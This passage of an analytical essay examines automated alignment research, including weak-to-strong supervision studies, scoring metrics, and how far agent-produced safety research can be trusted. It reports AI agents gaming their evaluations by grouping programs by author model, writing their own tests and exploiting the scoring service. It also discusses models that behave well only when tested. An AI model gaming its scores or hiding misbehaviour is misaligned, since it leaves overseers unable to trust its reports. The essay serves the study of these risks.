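The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. In the table, reply A is better and reply B is longer.

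| What the model does | *p*, with A first | *p′*, with B first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Prefers the longer reply | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Always picks the first reply | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cannot decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The score eliminates the last two habits but can't distinguish the first two. Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in CCS itself, which picked up Alice's opinion as readily as the truth. Only the weak labels in the first three steps can steer the student away from preferring long replies, and they won't if the supervisor has the same preference.

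Another method, which scored 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation. It favours examples whose labels can be predicted from the model's activations and whose neighbours have the same label. By Lang and colleagues' reasoning, this should remove scattered errors but tend to keep isolated clusters of them.

### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution test

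On the mathematics testbed, an agent found that the most frequent answer to each problem was often correct. If five solutions to a problem end in 12, 12, 12, 7 and 30, a rule that accepts only the most frequent answer passes the first three and rejects the others. The rule doesn't use the supervisor's labels or require the student to judge the reasoning in a solution.

The researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts on the coding testbed. They made half the programs at every level of difficulty correct, so that difficulty would not predict correctness, and they collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. An agent still grouped the programs by the model that had written them, then found which groups contained more correct ones. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which bypassed both the supervisor and the student. Agents exploited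 the scoring service too.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they patched the testbeds, the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting the number of scores helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their attempts and used the same tricks.

Some of the shortcuts also raised the PGR on the OOD splits for mathematics and coding, so passing that test didn't show that a method had used the weak labels as intended. The OOD problems were different or harder, but the features the shortcuts depended on probably stayed the same. For example, correct solutions would still tend to share an answer, and a program that failed a valid test would still be wrong.

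PGR can't detect this, since a student that made no use of the weak labels could still have a PGR of 1. Shuffling the weak labels and running the method again would be a partial check. The most-frequent-answer rule would score the same, while a method that learned something from the labels should get worse.

Some of the shortcuts would also be more useful than others outside the experiment. Running tests is a good way to check a program if someone can write the tests, but it provides no evidence about tasks that can't be tested. Choosing the most frequent answer, like peer prediction, fails when most of the models make the same mistake.

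Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks, so the 0.97 doesn't come from a trick anyone recognised. But the researchers hadn't foreseen any of the tricks they found, so checking the entries can't fully rule out that they missed one.

### Two methods on two new tasks

Testing the methods on new tasks provides better evidence. The researchers took two methods that agents had developed on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding. They could adjust numerical settings but not add or remove any part of a method.

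| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| The best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A second method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The researchers' best method scored about half as much on coding as the agents' best one. A method that had only fitted the chat test questions, or a quirk of the chat data, would probably not have done this well on mathematics, so the result is good evidence that the agents found something more widely useful.

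The second method depended heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate on coding than on mathematics. This explains the method's failure, but a company could have predicted it only by knowing how accurate those answers were, which requires at least a few correct labels for the new task.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about helpful replies. The best version improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

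This method had scored 0.78 on the original chat task. It first has the untrained strong model judge which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the model's judgements with the supervisor's labels into corrected labels for the student. After training, it uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates and repeats the process.

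Suppose the supervisor prefers reply B. The table shows the corrected probability that reply A is better, in three invented cases.

| Strong model's probability for A | Supervisor's accuracy on such examples | Corrected probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.31 |
| 0.55 | 60% | 0.45 |

In the first case, the strong model overrules an unreliable supervisor. In the third, the supervisor is just as unreliable, but the strong model's own preference is too weak to overrule it, so the label stays the same. Wen and colleagues say something like this happened in production, where the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect the problem was how they asked, because they had the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

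Accounts of the production test have mixed up two methods. Anthropic describes it as a trial of the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this under a headline about results that vanished in production. But according to the technical report, the method tested was the one that scored 0.78, not the 0.97 method or the 0.93 method built on CCS. The test shows that one good result on small models didn't carry over to a large one. It is weak evidence about the best method, which the researchers don't report testing at that scale.

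Ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the small Qwen models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. An agent that tests ideas only on small models would discard these ideas.

### Better evaluations, or tasks nobody can evaluate

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for problems with a measurable outcome. They think the hard part is now designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. They recommend giving agents several datasets to work on and testing the results on entirely new ones. They spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, though they expect that to change if agents keep optimising for scores alone.

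Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that the results don't mean current models are general-purpose alignment researchers. But it hopes that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects could be used to train agents to judge research that has no simple score.

Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is more enthusiastic in *Import AI 454*. He calls the study a very early sign that AI research can be automated, and considers the choice of research directions people's only meaningful contribution. This understates their role, because people also chose the metric, built the testbeds, and recognised that some of the high scores were worthless.

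*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the sceptical reading, which starts from those human contributions. It treats the study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents optimise a metric and people judge whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. The paper predicts that agents will later devise their own metrics. A flaw in such a metric would be harder to spot and would affect all the research that relied on it.

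It also argues that nobody can directly measure how well a method generalises to a task that nobody can evaluate. This bears on Anthropic's hope for research that has no simple score. The researchers used an answer key to find out that their second method failed on coding, but they would have no such key for research-level proofs.

### Since April 2026

The code and data are public, but no independent group seems to have published a replication by early October 2026. A replication could start with a different pair of models, since the reported results for the best method cover only one pair.

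Related studies support parts of both readings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives early evidence that agents can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with other critical parts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports further success with automated researchers, though only on failures that benchmarks or auditing tools can measure.

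*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) set two agents to build and improve a system for Quran recitation data. One stuck to general methods even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the examples it was scored on. After the researchers told the agents about a held-out split, the second agent stopped memorising and the large difference between their scores disappeared. Their systems still differed in how well they handled rare events.

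*Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes further and keeps the test data away from its agents. The agents have twelve hours to improve a method using training data and, where available, validation data, and a person runs the final test after they finish. An agent therefore can't select a lucky seed by its test score. But if the most frequent answer were usually correct in both the training and the test data, the agent could find that pattern in the training data and use it to score well on the final test.

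## Deciding whether to trust a model on work nobody can fully check

Suppose a company's AI agents have produced 10,000 results in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The company wants to use these results to decide whether its next model is safe to release. Its experts don't have time to check them all, and there are some that nobody can check with confidence.

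### Checking a random sample

The experts could start by checking 300 results chosen at random. If a share *p* of all the results were wrong, and the experts caught every error they came across, the probability of finding no errors would be

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

The chance that the experts find no errors is about 5% if 1% of the results are wrong, and lower if more are wrong. If they find none, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the results are wrong. As a rule of thumb, if *n* checks turn up no errors, the limit is 3/*n*.

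An error rate of 1% would still mean about 100 wrong results. If the release decision depended on 50 particular results all being right, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error among them could be as high as 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Experts also miss things. If they catch only a share *s* of the errors they come across, the limit rises to about 3/(*ns*).

| Share of errors the experts catch | Limit on the error rate after 300 clean checks | Wrong results among 10,000 |
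|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | Up to 100 |
| One in two | 2% | Up to 200 |
| One in five | 5% | Up to 500 |
| One in twenty | 20% | Up to 2,000 |
| None | No limit | Up to 10,000 |

Experts may catch a larger share of some kinds of error than of others. Suppose they notice every coding mistake but never notice a certain kind of faulty inference, and they check 300 results without finding an error. Their checks suggest that at most about 1% of all results contain coding mistakes. But they would have found nothing wrong even if every result contained the faulty inference, and more checks by the same experts would not reveal it.

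The company could estimate the share by planting errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. If the experts found 20 of 100 planted errors, the company could use the 5% limit. But the errors that agents make in ordinary work may be harder to find than the ones they plant.

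The sample must also come from the work the company relies on. Checking 300 routine experiments gives no upper bound on the number of errors in the few dozen judgements about what those experiments mean for the new model. The company's experts could check all of those judgements, but that is the part of the work they find hardest to check.

### What a thorough check costs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried thorough expert checking in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing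 budget to write a paper. Researchers from the original teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results. The agents could not look up the original teams' findings.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. In the paper on unfamiliar data, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no useful signal existed. Rerunning its code would not have exposed this error, because the experimental results were real.

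The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the experts. This isn't enough evidence that the company could use such a reviewer instead of experts. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same faults.

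Each review took days of an expert's time, which is partly why the study covered only two papers. At two days each, 300 reviews would take 600 working days. The company would also struggle to find equally qualified reviewers, because most of its agents' questions are ones that nobody has already spent months answering.

### Why human approval is a poor guide

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that automated alignment research could be dangerously misleading even if the agents doing it have no hidden aims. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about how a model will behave after release.

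Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training on their feedback removes 76 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The agent now makes 24 errors, and reviewers would notice 4 of them. Its research has improved, but the share of errors that reviewers catch has fallen from 80% to about 17%.

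Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers are under pressure to hurry.

Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion if people treat them as independent when they aren't. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would clear it would be about one in ten million. But suppose half of each study's risk comes from a shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten studies would clear the model if it were false. The chance that all ten clear it is then about 10%, although each study is as reliable as before.

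People make these mistakes in research too, and later experiments often correct them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, until experiments and new theory led them to abandon the idea. The paper acknowledges this but argues that alignment researchers can't rely on later experiments to correct their mistakes in time. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

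In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research consists of experiments, and people have a good record of judging experimental work in fields such as biology and physics. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using that work to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

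The two rejected papers give some support to both sides. The agents made their worst mistakes when interpreting experiments, but the experts easily spotted them.

### Choosing problems that have a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided hard-to-supervise tasks for this reason in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure, so that they could use benchmark scores to judge whether a remedy worked. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then searched for ways to train these failures out of small models.

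The agents never saw the test examples, and one benchmark for each failure was hidden from them. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing generally still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of benchmarks mattered, since methods developed on only one benchmark did not generalise.

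The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

This is much better evidence than expert approval of a paper's argument, but it supports a narrower claim. Somebody still has to decide whether a deception benchmark covers the kinds of deception that would matter after release, and an AI model grades some of the benchmarks.

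Chen and colleagues also had an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 examples, the agent brought the model's scores on the ten failures close to those of the released model. This result is more encouraging than the earlier one, in which the weak-to-strong method failed to improve Claude Sonnet 4, but Chen and colleagues caution that ten failures don't measure a model's overall alignment.

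### The test that nobody can safely run

Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a model in situations where bad behaviour would do little harm. They need to know how it will behave where it has a real chance to escape their control, but they can't test it there, because if it failed they might not get a second attempt.

The company has the same problem with its safety research, because the first real test of a claim that the new model is safe would be to release it.

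Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes trust impossible. A person can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even though the friend has never had the chance. Engineers got the moon landing right the first time. But with advanced AI, people may misjudge a model's behaviour even in safe tests, and the model may behave well only because it knows it is being tested.

He uses fans of American football teams to show when a test can stand in for the real case. Suppose a button would help a model with almost any task, and its developers train it never to press the button. They can't test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, but they can leave fans of several other teams out of the training and see whether the model still avoids the button with them. If it does, they have good reason to expect that it will also avoid the button with Dolphins fans.

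The comparison works because nothing about Dolphins fans should affect the button. A real chance to seize power might well affect a model's behaviour, and it also makes the situation too dangerous to test. Developers could try to fool the model into thinking it had such a chance, but Carlsmith expects a sufficiently capable model to see through the pretence.

### Trust based on many testbeds

Developers might still learn enough from safe tests to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Carlsmith suggests running easy-to-hard tests on problems people can grade, to get evidence about harder problems they can't. Developers can study models far more thoroughly than psychologists can study people, because they can repeat a situation many times, change one detail and compare differently trained versions.

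*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, proposes a varied set of such tests. Each would pair a narrow kind of training with a measure of what the model learned from it, so researchers could see which changes to training alter the outcome. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, recommends tests on models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Its author expects these tests to provide the strongest evidence that a training method is safe once people can no longer judge the results directly.

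All of this depends on the real task resembling the tests in whatever determines the model's behaviour. If a method passed 20 tests out of 20, the sampling calculation would put its failure rate at 14% or less. That limit holds only for tasks drawn at random from the same pool as the tests, which excludes tasks nobody can check.

*Automation collapse* raises probably the strongest objection to relying on tests. A good result is reassuring only if there is an argument that the tests would have caught an unsafe system. People must either supply that argument or check one written by an AI, so testing still requires difficult judgement. It may require less, though, since one argument about a set of tests could be easier to check than 10,000 separate results.

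### Trust based on evidence from inside the model

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a more capable model will be better at acting well during a test, but not necessarily better at avoiding thoughts about the test. Tools that read a model's internal activations might therefore still work when its behaviour is no longer informative. Carlsmith adds that knowing what a model was trying to do would give people evidence about its work even when they couldn't judge the work itself. The impossibility theorem about eliciting latent knowledge doesn't rule out this approach.

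The model must represent the relevant fact or intention in a form the tools can find, and the tools must still work on the new task. Carlsmith doubts that either condition is guaranteed. Researchers are far from understanding any large model completely enough to be confident they have missed nothing important, and a model more capable than people may use concepts no person can understand.

Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs and intentions would not show the company that the model's research was right. In the two rejected papers, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agent that dismissed all internal signals after trying a few may have been sincere. Evidence from inside the model can help rule out deliberate deception, but an honest mistake could still go unnoticed.

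### Trust based on better supervision

The company could also improve its checking, so that it has to assume less about how its agents generalise. Researchers call this scalable oversight. The company might divide a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer, or have two AI systems debate it until a person only needs to judge one disputed step. Carlsmith notes that the first goal is fairly modest, because people would only need to evaluate research as good as that of the best human experts, not research far beyond theirs.

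Dividing the work into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and sound judgements about the parts lead to a sound judgement about the whole. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however small each worker's task. *Automation collapse* adds that an AI might detect that an argument contains an error without being able to show people where it is.

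*Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the most serious objection, which is about combining judgements on the parts into a judgement on the whole. In an ordinary debate, resolving one disputed step can settle a logical argument, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates. These may share assumptions, like the ten studies that fail together, and existing methods have no good way to account for that overlap.

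The paper suggests testing new methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would use the method, and the experts' verdicts would serve as the hidden answers. This would directly measure how much the method helps. The company would then have to assume that a method that helps non-experts reach expert judgements will also help experts with work that is beyond them.

### What the company could rely on

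The company could use all three kinds of evidence, but they are not independent. Researchers use testbeds to validate their tools for reading activations, and many of the answers used to score those testbeds come from human judgement. If the experts share a misconception about what deception looks like, it could affect the tests, the readings and the supervision at once.

Random checks with planted errors can justify relying on the agents for code, calculations and repeatable experiments, up to an error rate the company has measured. Varied benchmarks that the agents never see can provide similar support for methods that reduce a known failure. Neither kind of test gives an error rate for the judgement that the new model is safe, and none of the three grounds for trust can yet replace one, because their main premises are not well enough established. On the evidence available in October 2026,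 the company would not be justified in letting its agents' assessment decide whether to release the model.

It could give more weight to a warning from the same agents. To show that the model is dangerous, they need only produce one serious failure that people can examine, whereas a claim of safety covers every situation the model might meet. People would still have to examine the failure carefully because, as *Automation collapse* points out, an agent could reword a harmless request many times until one version happened to trigger bad behaviour, and then present it as something that would occur in ordinary use.
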